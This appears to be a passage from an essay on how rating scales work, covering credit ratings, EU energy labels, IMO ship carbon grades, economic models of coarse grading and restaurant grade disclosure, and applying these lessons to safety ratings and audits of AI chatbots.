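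Averaging doesn't stop a developer from training a system on prompts that closely resemble the test. To detect that, a rater needs to compare the official result with one the developer couldn't prepare for, as Goeschl did. Outsiders also need scores to look for bunching, because a list of systems rated Very Good won't show whether half of them scored between 1.9% and 2%.

### The investment-grade boundary

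Rules that refer to a grade can make one cut-off matter far more than the others. A bond that goes from A− to BBB+ drops one notch, as does a bond that goes from BBB− to BB+, but only the second loses its investment-grade status. Some funds' mandates then require them to sell it, funds that track an investment-grade index sell it when it leaves the index, and insurers that keep it must hold more capital.

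In 2011 the economists Andrew Ellul, Chotibhak Jotikasthira and Christian Lundblad found that the insurers under the most regulatory pressure were the most likely to sell downgraded bonds. The bonds most exposed to this selling fell in price and later rebounded, which suggests that the selling itself, and not only bad news about the borrowers, had partly caused the fall.

Companies also act before their rating changes. Darren Kisgen, another economist, found in 2006 that companies close to an upgrade or a downgrade issued less debt relative to shares than other companies, a difference of about 1% of their assets a year. Borrowing less makes a company safer, so at least part of the response to these cut-offs is real improvement.

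After the financial crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 told US federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. Bank regulators kept the phrase "investment grade" but redefined it, so a bank now has to judge for itself whether a borrower can meet its commitments. In 2013 the EU told financial firms not to rely on ratings mechanically. These reforms removed some of the official reasons for sudden sales, but they did not change private mandates or indexes, and American insurance regulators still use the letter grades. One drawback of the reforms is that two banks can now reach different judgements about the same bond, and a supervisor has to examine both.

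A government could create the same problem in AI by buying only chatbots rated Good or better. A system whose rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.9% to 6.0% could then lose every public contract, while one whose rate rose from 2.1% to 5.9% would lose none.

### How A became A+++ and then A again

Grade cut-offs also become outdated as products improve. EU fridges began carrying classes from A to G in 1995, under a 1992 law. *How Effective are Energy Labels?* (Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven, 2025) recounts that appliances improved until A could no longer distinguish the best of them. In 2010 the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above A. The main attraction of this was probably that it spared makers from lowering the grades of existing appliances.

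The new classes soon filled up. Schleich, Durand and Brugger, in *How effective are EU MEPS and energy labels for cold appliances*, estimate that the labels and legal minimums of 2010 and 2011 together raised the market share of fridges rated A+ or better by 15 to 38 percentage points. This was good for efficiency but made the label less useful. Once the EU had banned new fridges below A+, even the worst fridge a maker could launch had a grade that sounded better than an A, and new fridges used only three of the scale's ten classes. Survey participants had already given efficiency less weight when they saw the plus signs.

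The 2017 regulation brought back A to G, with rules meant to keep the top class from filling up again. When the European Union rescales a label, it must set the classes so that it expects no products in A at the start and expects most models to take at least ten years to get there. If the technology is moving faster than that, both A and B must start empty.

The regulation also requires the Commission to review a label for rescaling when it expects further technical progress and estimates that either 30% of the units sold are in class A or 50% are in A and B together. The condition about progress makes sense for fridges. If nobody can build a better one, a crowded top class is accurate, and stretching the scale would only exaggerate small differences.

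The regulation also treats a top class that stays empty as a possible failure. If a label hasn't met either condition after eight years, the Commission has to find out why it hasn't worked.

The Commission has up to 36 months from its estimate to present the finished review, and then it must pass new rules and give shops time to change the labels. If class A started with 30% of sales and gained ten points a year, it would hold 60% by the end of a 36-month review. CLASP's *Evolving the EU Energy Label*, a case study from a nonprofit that promotes efficient appliances, nevertheless recommends setting the triggers and the details of the changeover in advance. That seems right, because a maker whose products are all in class A has a strong reason to oppose a rescaling once it is proposed.

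### What rescaling does to comparisons

Topten's *New Energy Label since 1. March 2021* lists fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions among the first products to switch, and lamps followed that September. According to Doganoglu and colleagues, a fridge rated A+++ on the old label could get anything from B to F on the new one, so no table can convert old letters into new ones. Someone replacing an A++ fridge with one rated D couldn't tell from the letters whether the new one was more efficient.

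The changeover was also confusing in shops. Makers had to supply both labels for four months beforehand, and shops had 14 working days to replace the old labels with the new ones. But some discontinued models could keep the old label until the end of November 2021, so for up to nine months a product rated A++ on the old scale could stand next to a more efficient one rated C on the new scale.

The yearly consumption figure let researchers compare fridges from before and after the label change. Doganoglu and colleagues used it to study sales in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland from 2019 to 2022. After they allowed for size and other features, average consumption fell following the change in all four countries, by between 3.3% (France) and 4.2% (Belgium). They couldn't have measured any trend if they had recorded only the letter grades. Consumption figures are less reliable for such comparisons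 when a new label also comes with a new test, which the regulation allows.

They don't attribute that fall to the new label, since fridges might have improved anyway. To isolate the label's effect on shoppers, they simulated what people would have bought in February 2021, a month before the switch, if the same fridges had carried the new letters. Average consumption would have been 0.7% to 2.2% lower, depending on the country. Replacing all F and G fridges with models rated E would have cut it by 9.6% to 15.5%, though prices would have risen by 6.4% to 9.4%. The simulation leaves out any better fridges that makers designed because class A was empty again, so it may understate the rescaling's effect. Even so, restoring a scale's resolution seems to change purchases much less than removing the worst products.

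### A scale that tightens on a timetable

The EU moves its cut-offs only when the top grade fills up. AILuminate ties most of its cut-offs to a reference system, so they move whenever the reference does. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, announces years ahead how much harder each grade of its carbon-intensity rating will become to earn.

Since 2023, ships of at least 5,000 gross tons have received a grade from A to E each year. For a bulk carrier, the grade depends on the year's carbon dioxide emissions divided by the product of the ship's cargo capacity and the distance it sailed. The required level for this figure starts from what similar ships achieved in 2019 and falls every year. Under the IMO's guidelines, a bulk carrier gets a C if its figure is between 0.94 and 1.06 times the required level, a D up to 1.18 times, and an E above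 that.

The table follows a bulk carrier that always emits 5% less than the 2019 level for its size.

| Year | Required cut from 2019 | Ship's result ÷ required level | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5% | 1.00 | C |
| 2025 | 9% | 1.04 | C |
| 2026 | 11% | 1.07 | D |
| 2028 | 16.25% | 1.13 | D |
| 2030 | 21.5% | 1.21 | E |

The ship doesn't change, but its owner can see both downgrades coming years in advance. That notice helps because ships last for decades and are expensive to modify. A ship rated E, or rated D three years in a row, needs a plan for getting back to a C. The IMO sets no fine, which environmental groups regard as a serious weakness.

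Shipowners complain more about what the rating measures. Suppose a ship normally sails 60,000 nautical miles a year and emits 20,000 tonnes. Port congestion then cuts its sailing by a quarter, to 45,000 miles, and it emits 15,000 tonnes on the way and 1,000 tonnes while it waits. Its total emissions have fallen by a fifth, but its emissions per mile have risen by almost 7%, enough to take a bulk carrier from the middle of C to a D. The formula also uses a ship's cargo capacity rather than the cargo it carries, so an empty voyage, which burns less fuel, can improve the grade. And the company that charters the ship often chooses its speed and ports, while the owner bears the consequences of the grade.

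A timetable can't solve these problems and makes them more pressing, because a ship with a bad route gets closer to a D every year. In 2025 the IMO finished the first phase of a review by setting the cuts for 2027 to 2030, and left the arguments about the formula to a second phase. Owners therefore know how strict the grades will be in 2030, but not necessarily what they will measure.

### Cut-offs for systems that improve within months

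AI developers can replace a model several times in the life of one energy label. Suppose the typical new chatbot gives 4% unsafe answers this year and that rate halves every year, while Heron stays at 3.2%. Fixed cut-offs remain at 2%, 6% and 12%. Moving cut-offs are always half, one and a half and three times the typical new chatbot's rate. Scheduled cut-offs start at the fixed values and fall by a quarter each year. The table shows the grades under each approach, with the new chatbot's first and Heron's second in each cell.

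| Year | New chatbot's rate | Fixed | Moving | Scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | Good, Good | Good, Good | Good, Good |
| 1 | 2% | Very Good, Good | Good, Fair | Good, Good |
| 2 | 1% | Very Good, Good | Good, Poor | Very Good, Good |
| 3 | 0.5% | Very Good, Good | Good, Poor | Very Good, Fair |

With fixed cut-offs, a school that has decided to accept Good doesn't need to reconsider, because Good still means less than 6% unsafe answers. But after a year the typical new chatbot has the second-highest grade, and its rate of unsafe answers can halve twice more without a buyer seeing any change in the grade. The moving reference keeps separating new systems from old ones, but the typical developer cuts unsafe answers by seven-eighths and still gets a Good. The typical new chatbot would also get a Good if the whole field got worse.

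The schedule works only if the rater predicts the pace of progress correctly. Here it guessed too low, and many new systems reach Very Good by the second year. If it guessed too high, developers' ratings would fall towards Poor even though nobody knew how to do better. The IMO can plan years ahead because ships change slowly, but a rater of AI systems would do better to announce one step at a time. Energy Star's experience suggests that a year's notice can be enough, since fridge makers launched compliant models the same year the government announced the new requirement.

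The EU's ten years of headroom would be impractical at this pace. After ten halvings, a typical rate of 4% would fall to about 0.004%. A tester would need roughly 77,000 prompts without an unsafe answer to show with 95% confidence that a system was below that rate, and the judging software would have to make almost no mistakes.

AILuminate would run into a related problem much sooner. Its limit for Excellent is fixed at 0.1%, while Very Good ends at half the reference's rate. If the reference's rate fell to 0.2%, the two limits would meet and Very Good would disappear. The judging software's false alarms may keep the measured rate from falling that far, but they would then also keep the scale from tightening further.

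It makes more sense for an AI rater to borrow the EU's triggers without its delays, because the rater has no stickers to replace in shops. If the test stays the same and the rater has kept the scores, it can regrade every system in a day and publish the old and new grades side by side. A contract could then require "Good on the 2026 scale", and the meaning of that requirement wouldn't change during the contract. If the prompts change as well, the rater has to test the old systems again, and their developers may no longer offer them.

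A rater may also have to tighten a safety scale's cut-offs while the top grade is still empty, because the same rate of unsafe answers can become more dangerous as models become more capable. A 3% rate is more dangerous from a model that can guide someone through making a weapon than from one that can only repeat a textbook. A trigger based on a crowded top grade would miss this change. On the AI Safety Index, for example, no company has scored above a C+ under the fixed standards, so the trigger would not be met.

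## Why a rater may inform more by reporting less

The argument that a score never leaves readers worse off than a grade assumes that the rater can rate the same products either way. If companies can decline a rating, some that would accept a "Pass" may refuse an exact score, and readers then learn very little about them.

### How a pass line draws in middling companies

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) models this choice. Each company knows the quality of its own product, while buyers know only how quality varies across the market. A rater announces how it will report its results, and each company decides whether to apply. Applying takes a fixed amount of time and trouble. The rater measures every applicant's quality without error, and buyers then pay what they expect a product to be worth given its rating or lack of one. The rater wants to minimize the average squared error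 of buyers' estimates, not to make a profit.

Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and applying costs 0.4. If the rater publishes exact scores and every company below some quality *x* stays out, buyers will value an unrated product at *x*/2. A company exactly at *x* gains nothing either way, so

*x* − 0.4 = *x*/2

which gives *x* = 0.8. A company at 0.7 would keep only 0.3 after paying to apply, but gets 0.4 if it stays unrated. Only the top fifth apply. Buyers know the quality of those companies exactly and treat all the others as 0.4, so the ratings reveal 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the variance in quality.

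Now suppose the rater publishes only whether a product is above 0.5. Passing products average 0.75 and the rest average 0.25. The difference of 0.5 is more than the cost of applying, so every company above the line applies, including the one at 0.7. Buyers overestimate that company slightly and underestimate the best ones, but they now know something about the whole market, because the pass line accounts for 75% of the variance.

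Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider an "honors" scheme, in which the rater publishes exact scores for the best products and only "Pass" for the next group. The last column of the table shows the cost of applying averaged over all companies, rated or not.

| What the rater publishes | Who applies | Variance revealed | Cost per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Above 0.8 | 49% | 0.08 |
| Pass above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 75% | 0.20 |
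| Pass above 0.4, exact scores above 0.8 | Above 0.4 | 87% | 0.24 |

The rater in the model ignores that last column. Buyers pay 0.5 on average under every scheme, so companies as a group never recover what they spend on applying. The extra information is worth having only if buyers use it well enough.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that when applying costs something, the best scheme is always either a single pass line or an honors scheme, never exact scores for every applicant. Several grades can be best if buyers already expect more from some companies than from others. A "Silver" may be worth applying for if a builder has a poor reputation, but not if it has an excellent one. And if most products in a market are good, a cost that many companies would pay for a "Pass" may deter all of them from applying for an exact score.

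### When the advantage disappears

Exact scores reveal much more than a pass line when applying costs little. At a cost of 0.1, every company above 0.2 would apply for a score, and the scores would reveal 99% of the variance, while the pass line would still reveal 75%. The two are equally informative at a cost of about 0.315.

If applying is free, even a mediocre company wants a score. The best of the unrated companies can always gain by separating itself from the others, and once it does, the next best has the same reason to apply. Only the very worst has nothing to gain, and buyers can infer its quality from its lack of a score. A compulsory rating has the same result, whatever it costs. In both cases exact scores reveal every company's quality, so using grades instead only loses information.

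Environmental labels mostly fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary labels in rich countries, and only five had exact grades or more than a few levels. All five compulsory labels did, though that is a small sample. The EU energy label is compulsory and still gives most of its space to a letter, so participation can't be the only reason for coarse grades. Another possible reason is that shoppers find numbers hard to use. In 2005 the US Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing the figures on the EnergyGuide label with stars, but the commission concluded from its own tests that consumers learned most from exact running costs.

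### Raters that sell certificates

A profit-seeking rater has a different reason to reveal little. Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) showed that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

In the same invented market, suppose companies pay nothing to apply except the rater's fee. Wherever the rater puts a pass line, products above it are worth 0.5 more on average than products below it, so the rater can charge just under 0.5. To inform buyers, it would put the line in the middle, but it makes more money by putting the line barely above 0, because nearly every company then passes and pays. It collects almost 0.5 per company, and buyers learn almost nothing. Companies still pay because buyers would assume that a product without the certificate was among the very worst.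 If the rater sold exact scores instead, its most profitable fee would be 0.25, which only the better half of companies would pay, so it would earn an average of 0.125 across all companies.

This extreme result holds only if quality is fixed. If nearly everyone passes, a producer has no reason to make a better product, and *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that a certifier must reveal some information when producers choose their own quality. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2024) study a market where sellers don't know their product's quality until they pay a certifier to find out. The certifier earns most when only some sellers find out, and buyers get partial information.

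Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a rival could offer exact scores to the best companies, which lose the most from being valued at 0.5 under the existing certificate. After they leave, that certificate is worth less, so the best of the remaining companies want to leave too.

Competition doesn't always help buyers this much. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) models certifiers that don't reveal which applicants they rejected. A rejected seller can then try a less demanding certifier, which gives buyers a reason to think less of the lower certificates. In this model, making certifiers publish their rejections benefits sellers and leaves buyers less informed about quality.

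### Two explanations for coarse credit ratings

Credit agencies may publish notches instead of exact default risks because investors wouldn't believe anything finer. *Information reliability and welfare* (Goel and Thakor, 2015) models an agency that cares about both the borrowers it rates and the investors who read its ratings. The agency would like to inflate ratings a little, but it would rather be accurate than inflate them a lot.

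A simplified example shows how this limits the number of grades. Suppose borrowers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the agency wants investors to believe that each borrower is 10 points better than it is. If the agency published exact scores, it would report a 60 as a 70, and investors would learn not to take its scores at face value. Suppose instead that it has two grades, with a cut-off at 30, so that investors take "Low" to mean 15 on average and "High" to mean 65. For a borrower at 25, the agency would like investors to believe 35. "Low" is 20 points below that and "High" is 30 points above it, so the agency truthfully says "Low". It prefers "Low" for every borrower below 30 and "High" for every borrower above 30, so investors can believe both grades. With this much bias, they could not believe a scale with three or more grades.

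Coarse ratings are a second-best solution here, because investors would do better with exact scores from an agency they could trust. *Seller paid Ratings* (2022) finds that precise ratings are feasible only if the rater discloses what sellers pay it. An AI rater that takes money from developers might make precise scores more believable by publishing the amounts.

Marginal Revolution's *When is coarse grading better?* (2018) adds that dishonesty is easier to spot on a coarse scale. Diners will notice if a guide gives three stars to many one-star restaurants, but hardly anyone could prove that a 73 should have been a 67. This is true of products in the middle of a grade, but near a cut-off, a rater can raise a company a whole grade by inflating its score very slightly.

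In *Can information imprecision be valuable?*, Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor (2024) offer another explanation for coarse ratings, which is that they can be better for the economy even if investors would believe exact ones. Their model has good, middling and bad borrowers. Middling borrowers have worthwhile projects only if their managers make an effort that lenders can't see.

Suppose two companies each need $100 million for a project that returns $150 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The good company's project succeeds 90% of the time. The middling company's project succeeds 60% of the time, or 80% if the company makes an effort that costs its owners the equivalent of $6 million.

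With exact ratings, lenders who expected the effort would ask the middling company to repay $125 million (100/0.8). That would leave its owners $25 million if the project succeeded. The effort adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, which would be worth only $5 million to them, so they wouldn't make the effort. Lenders can foresee this and refuse the loan.

If the agency puts both companies in one grade, lenders ask each to repay about $118 million (100/0.85). The effort is now worth 20% of $32 million, or about $6.5 million, to the owners of the middling company, so they make the effort. In effect, the good company subsidises the middling one. The table gives the total expected gain from both projects, after the cost of any effort.

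| Cost of the effort | Exact ratings | One grade for both |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $51 million | $51 million |
| $6 million | $35 million | $49 million |
| $10 million | $35 million | $25 million |

When the effort costs $4 million, the middling company makes the effort under either system. When it costs $10 million, the company never makes the effort, but with the shared grade it still gets a loan for a project that loses money on average. Coarse ratings therefore raise welfare only at costs between these, where the subsidy is enough to change what the middling company does.

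Agencies don't choose their scales for this reason. A monopoly agency in the model weighs a higher fee from good borrowers against a lower fee from more borrowers. With competition, an agency has to please the good borrowers, who don't want to subsidise others. In the example, the subsidy costs the good company about $5.9 million on average, so it would move to an agency that could prove its quality for less. Competition can make ratings finer or coarser, depending on how profitable projects are and how much precise ratings cost. Goel and Thakor found that competition can make ratings coarser, while in Lizzeri's model it can make them fully informative. A regulator therefore couldn't safely assume that more raters will mean finer ratings.

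### Grades that make people work

Coarse grades may also affect effort directly. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) show in *Grading exams* that students who care mainly about their class rank often work hardest when the teacher publishes letter grades instead of exact marks.

A strong student might get 80 without working and 95 with work, while a weak one gets 50 or 65. If they care only about rank and the teacher publishes exact marks, the strong student always comes first, so neither has a reason to work. If the teacher gives an A for 90 or more and a B for everything else, the strong student has to work to stay ahead. A single cut-off at 60 would motivate the weak student, who could get the same grade as the strong one by working. *Grading exams* finds that when abilities differ widely, the best fixed scale is always coarse and gives fewer A's than there are top students.

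If AI developers cared only about outranking each other, a safety rater could use coarse grades to motivate them to improve. A company far ahead of its rivals can relax under exact scores, but not if it shares a grade with them and could earn a higher one by improving. If customers instead respond to the size of the score, as in the Heron example, exact scores give even the leader a reason to keep improving. Nobody has yet measured which case is closer to how AI developers behave.

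### How much a few grades achieve

Even without these strategic reasons, a rater may lose little by using only a few grades. *Optimal Ratings and Market Outcomes* (Hopenhayn and Saeedi, 2019) models a market in which ratings shift sales from worse sellers to better ones. Two well-chosen grades achieve between 46% and 77% of the gain from full information, depending on how quality varies. *Optimal Simple Ratings* (Hopenhayn and Saeedi, 2026) finds that five grades typically achieve more than 90%. These figures are close to the shares of variance that the same numbers of grades retain, because when each seller's output rises in proportion to price, the cut-offs that bring the largest gain are also the ones that retain the most variance.

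The best cut-offs also depend on how easily good sellers can expand. If every seller can serve any number of customers at the same cost per customer, the best seller should serve everyone, and the pass line should be very high. If sellers can't expand at all, a rating can only keep out products that nobody would knowingly buy, so the line should be low. Chatbot companies are probably closer to the first case than restaurants are, at least when computing power isn't scarce, which favors a strict pass line if all buyers want the same thing.

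In this model, more information always increases the total gain, so the only case for grades is that they are simple. But if sellers increase output by less and less as prices rise, better information reduces total output and leaves consumers worse off, while sellers' profits increase.

### The same grade from different raters

In all these models, a rater's grade means the same thing for everyone. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Informative Grading Requires Cross-Course Comparability*, examine the case where it doesn't. They wrote after Harvard began debating a limit on the share of A's in each course. A student's performance depends on both ability and course difficulty, and a single letter grade combines the two.

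Suppose a student's mark is ability minus difficulty, and every course gives an A from 90, a B from 80 and a C from 70. A student with ability 96 takes a course with difficulty 5 and gets 91, an A. A student with ability 98 takes one with difficulty 20 and gets 78, a C. Any difference in difficulty can put two students in the wrong order if they are near a cut-off. If the difference is larger than the width of a grade, as here, the weaker student can finish two grades ahead. Gans and Kominers prove that no fixed set of cut-offs can rule out such reversals once abilities and courses vary enough. Publishing the marks wouldn't help, because 91 and 78 are in the wrong order too.

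If a university assigned courses at random, students with higher grades would still have higher ability on average, under fairly mild statistical conditions. But if students choose their courses and the strongest prefer the hardest ones, an A may even be a sign of a weaker student.

Limiting how many students get A's doesn't solve the problem, and it creates another because an A then depends on who else took the course, much as an AILuminate grade depends on the reference system.

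Safety raters with different tests are like courses of different difficulty. If developers can choose their rater, those with unsafe systems have a reason to look for an easy test. A system rated "Good" by one rater could then be less safe than a system rated "Fair" by another. Requiring every rater to set the cutoff for "Good" at 6% would make this harder to notice but no less likely.

Gans and Kominers propose comparing students who took some of the same courses. With enough overlap, an observer can estimate how hard each course was and adjust for it. Raters could create that overlap by all testing a few of the same systems. In the earlier example, Heron and another chatbot had unsafe-response rates about 1.7 times as high on a second tester's harder prompts, so a third chatbot that got 6% on those prompts would probably get about 3.5% on the easier ones. The adjustment works only if the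 harder prompts affect every system in roughly the same way, and two shared systems are far too few to check this. If a chatbot had an unusual weakness, its adjusted score would be wrong.

### Restaurants that could choose whether to post a grade

Maricopa County in Arizona offers a partial test of the theories about participation. Since October 2011, health inspectors there have arrived unannounced and asked the restaurant's manager to decide, before the inspection, whether the county should post the resulting grade, from A to D, on its website. If the manager declines, the website shows "not participating" but still lists every violation, so a determined reader can work out the grade.

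*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) studied about 65,000 of these inspections up to March 2013. Posting costs no money, so if managers could foresee their grades and diners drew the right conclusion from a missing grade, nearly every restaurant should have agreed to post. Only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. The rate was 66% for restaurants that earned an A, 49% for a B, and 30% for a C or D.

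The order of those three rates fits the theory, since better restaurants gain more from posting. But a third of the A restaurants stayed out, and managers agreed to post less often when the A was strong than when it was weak (60% against 67%, counting each restaurant's latest inspection). Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model explains why a restaurant with a weak A should be keen to post, since it shares a letter with better ones, but not why one with a strong A should be less keen.

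Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants that declined to post their grade were showing that they didn't need it. A restaurant that expects excellent reviews can afford to ignore a grade it would share with mediocre rivals. Yelp reviews support this explanation. About 46% of the A restaurants that declined were popular on Yelp, compared with 22.5% of those that posted. Strong A restaurants were especially likely to decline if they had good reviews, and B restaurants showed no such pattern. If the explanation is right, a grade can be so coarse that it attracts middling candidates and drives away the best, though an honors scheme might bring the best ones back.

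The study can't show whether grades attract more participants than scores do, because the county never offered restaurants the choice of posting an exact score. Managers also didn't know their grade when they decided whether to participate. 47% of restaurants with a B at one inspection got an A at the next, which helps explain why some restaurants ended up posting a C or D.

The results are a reason not to treat a missing grade as an admission of a bad one. Of the inspections without a posted grade, 49% would have earned an A. The reported figures imply that about 70% of posted grades were A's, so a missing grade was a bad sign about a restaurant, but not a strong one.

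### AI companies that can't decline a grade

Five of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index (56%) answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The Institute also used public documents, so it still graded the four that didn't answer. The 56% therefore doesn't measure the same thing as the restaurants' 58%, since restaurants that declined had no posted grade.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument for coarse grades therefore doesn't apply to the Index's overall rating. A company can't avoid the rating by refusing to apply, so publishing a C instead of 2.28 doesn't bring in more companies. Their model predicts that raters who don't need permission will publish finer results, as camera reviewers do. SaferAI and Gray Swan give percentages, and the Institute gives a score as well as a letter. MLCommons, which leaves out systems whose providers object, publishes only grades for its English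 results. This pattern fits the prediction, but with four raters it could easily be a coincidence.

A coarse grade could discourage companies from answering the survey, which provides some of the evidence behind the grade. Answering takes staff time and may reveal something embarrassing. If one good answer persuaded one reviewer to raise one grade, the company's overall score would barely move and its letter would rarely change. A company in the middle of the C range that cared only about its letter would therefore have little reason to reply. We can't tell from one survey of nine companies whether any of them reasoned this way, because the Institute published both a letter and a score.

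Reviewers also have to decide how to interpret silence from the four companies that didn't answer. In theory, they should assume the worst if answering is easy and the company knows what it would have to say. Restaurant managers had better excuses for silence than large AI companies do, since a manager might have been out when the inspector called. But an AI company may also decline because it distrusts the rater or its lawyers object, so its silence is some evidence of weak practices but not proof.

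When a rater works without companies' consent, the other assumptions in these models are affected in different ways. The models of participation assume that the rater measures quality perfectly, which is least realistic when it sees only what companies choose to publish. Lizzeri's certifier reveals little because the companies it rates pay its fees, so that motive disappears if they pay nothing. The problem Goel and Thakor describe can remain, because a rater may want to stay on good terms with companies whose help it needs next year. Readers may also suspect a campaigning organization of the opposite bias, towards severity, which would give them the same reason to discount its decimal scores. The results on effort, on the number of grades and on comparing raters don't depend on consent.

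## Reporting a grade and a score together for AI systems

A rater that doesn't depend on companies' consent can publish a grade and a score together, as the AI Safety Index does. Heron's rater could print "Good", with "3.2% unsafe responses (2.9% to 3.5%)" underneath and a note that Good covers rates between 2% and 6%. A buyer in a hurry could read only the grade. A school that tolerates at most 3% could see from the range that Heron's rate might be above or below its limit, which neither the grade nor the 3.2% alone would show.

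Adding the score and interval to the grade still doesn't show which hazards Heron's unsafe answers involve. Developers may also keep aiming for the grade cut-offs. European fridge makers did this with their declared figures, even though the label prints yearly consumption as well as the class.

A profile gives a separate grade for each domain, so a buyer who cares mainly about privacy can ignore the rest. But a profile often can't rank two products. If Heron has an A for privacy and a D for transparency, and a rival has the reverse, the buyer has to decide which matters more. It is more reasonable to ask this of a hospital's purchasing department than of a parent choosing a homework helper.

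A rater can also give the public a grade and let regulators see all the data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends something similar for audits of leading AI developers. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public would get a standard summary of what the auditors examined, what they concluded and how confident they were. Limiting who sees the full data lets auditors use trade secrets as evidence, and a regulator with the data can apply its own cut-offs. But outside researchers can't look for bunching in the scores or regrade old products when the scale changes. A rater could often avoid this problem by publishing the scores and keeping only the test prompts and company documents secret, since a percentage reveals little about either.

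### How VDE SPEC 90012 turns answers into letters

VDE SPEC 90012, from the German engineering association VDE, is a detailed design for a profile that uses the same letters as the EU energy label, A to G. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) starts from five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each value has several criteria, each criterion has several indicators, and each indicator is a question with a list of possible answers, called observables.

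For example, one criterion for transparency is the documentation of data sets, and one of its indicators is whether the developer has documented where the data came from. Structured datasheets that describe who collected the data, and how, earn an A, while no documentation earns a G.

To combine the letters, the assessor converts them into numbers, from 0 for A to 6 for G. The assessor averages the indicators and rounds to a whole number to get the letter for the criterion, then averages the criteria and rounds again to get the letter for the value.

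Some indicators can override the average. If the answer to a "negative anchor" is a G, the whole criterion gets a G, because the product lacks something essential. An A on a "positive anchor" gives the whole criterion an A. If a product contains several models or data sets, only the worst answer counts for each indicator.

These overrides do not apply above the level of the criterion. Fairness has three criteria, which cover fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. A product with a G for the first and an A for the other two would average (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2, which is a C. A buyer might think from that C that the developer had made some effort to prevent discrimination, even though only the grades for working conditions and ecology raised it above a G. Publishing each criterion's grade would correct this impression.

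The rounding rule is also unclear. Hauschke and Hildebrandt tell assessors to round to the "next integer", and in their example 0.5 becomes 1. Three As and a B average 0.25, which rounds to an A if "next" means nearest and to a B if it means up. Two assessors who agree on every answer could therefore publish different grades.

The specification sets no minimum and has no overall grade. In *Operationalising Trust*, Hallensleben (2023) gives "Privacy A, Transparency D, Fairness B" as an example result and says the acceptable level for each use is a political decision that every jurisdiction will make differently. The label therefore describes a product and lets others decide what passes, as supporters of scores recommend. Companies can grade themselves, as appliance makers do, or hire an outside auditor. The IEEE Standards Association has since used the specification as one of three sources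 for a joint standard, which it hopes will lead to an AI trust label for global markets.

A later German standard for lower-risk AI does set minimum grades for passing. The OECD's *MISSION KI* explains that a company first decides how much protection its use needs, then rates its system from A to D. If a criterion has a high need for protection, the system must get an A on it. A system that distributes electricity might need strong transparency but little protection against discrimination. Good results elsewhere can't make up for failing a criterion that matters. The overall result is only pass or fail, but according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), the test report also shows how far the system complies and where it could improve.

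### Averages and caps

Suppose a rater used VDE's numbers to combine five domains into one letter. Heron gets a G for its response to users in crisis and an A in the other four domains, while a rival gets a C in all five.

| Chatbot | Domain grades | Average | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | A, A, A, A, G | 1.2 (B) | G |
| Rival | C, C, C, C, C | 2.0 (C) | C |

Heron looks better when its overall grade is averaged across domains, and far worse when that grade is capped at the grade of its worst domain. The cap is clearly the better guide for a chatbot that teenagers use.

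Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, rejects averaging for this reason. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes ratings on eight principles, such as fairness and responsible use of data, plus an overall rating. All use five levels, from Minimal to Unacceptable risk. The nonprofit's researchers judge the severity and likelihood of each harm they document. A negligible harm never rates above Low, however likely it is. A severe harm rates High if it is unlikely and Unacceptable if it is any more likely than that. A severe harm that happens often enough determines the overall rating, regardless of the product's strengths.

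Common Sense Media pays particular attention to "Red Lines", where a failure can do extreme and often irreversible damage. The current list covers suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and reinforcing delusions. The minimum for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis is currently 95%.

Like other pass lines, that minimum hides differences between the chatbots that meet it. If teenagers sent 100,000 such messages, a chatbot that detected 95% would miss 5,000 and one that detected 99.9% would miss 100, yet both would meet the standard. Sampling error can also let a chatbot pass when its true detection rate is below the minimum. If the test used 100 messages (an invented number), a chatbot with a true rate of 92% would pass about 18% of the time. Publishing the detection rate and the number of messages beside the rating would show how passing chatbots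 differ and let readers judge the sampling error.

Caps also make measurement error more serious, because one bad result can decide the grade. If a safe chatbot had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each of 12 tests, it would fail at least one 46% of the time. Most of those errors would have little effect on an average score. It therefore makes sense to reserve caps for a few severe harms and to test those harms most thoroughly.

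A cap gives a developer no credit until it fixes its worst domain. This is a good incentive if the worst domain is suicide prevention, but a poor one if it is the quality of the user manual. Common Sense Media leaves the final rating to its researchers' judgement rather than applying a strictly mechanical cap. This lets them consider context, such as whether parents can switch off a dangerous feature, but it makes the ratings harder for another rater to reproduce.

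### Grading the evidence separately

An interval shows how much a score might change with another sample of prompts, but not whether the company gave the tester a safer model than the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can trust an audit's findings.

| Level | What auditors do | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
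| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks or months, with limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Spend months on tests, records and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years with full access | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception |
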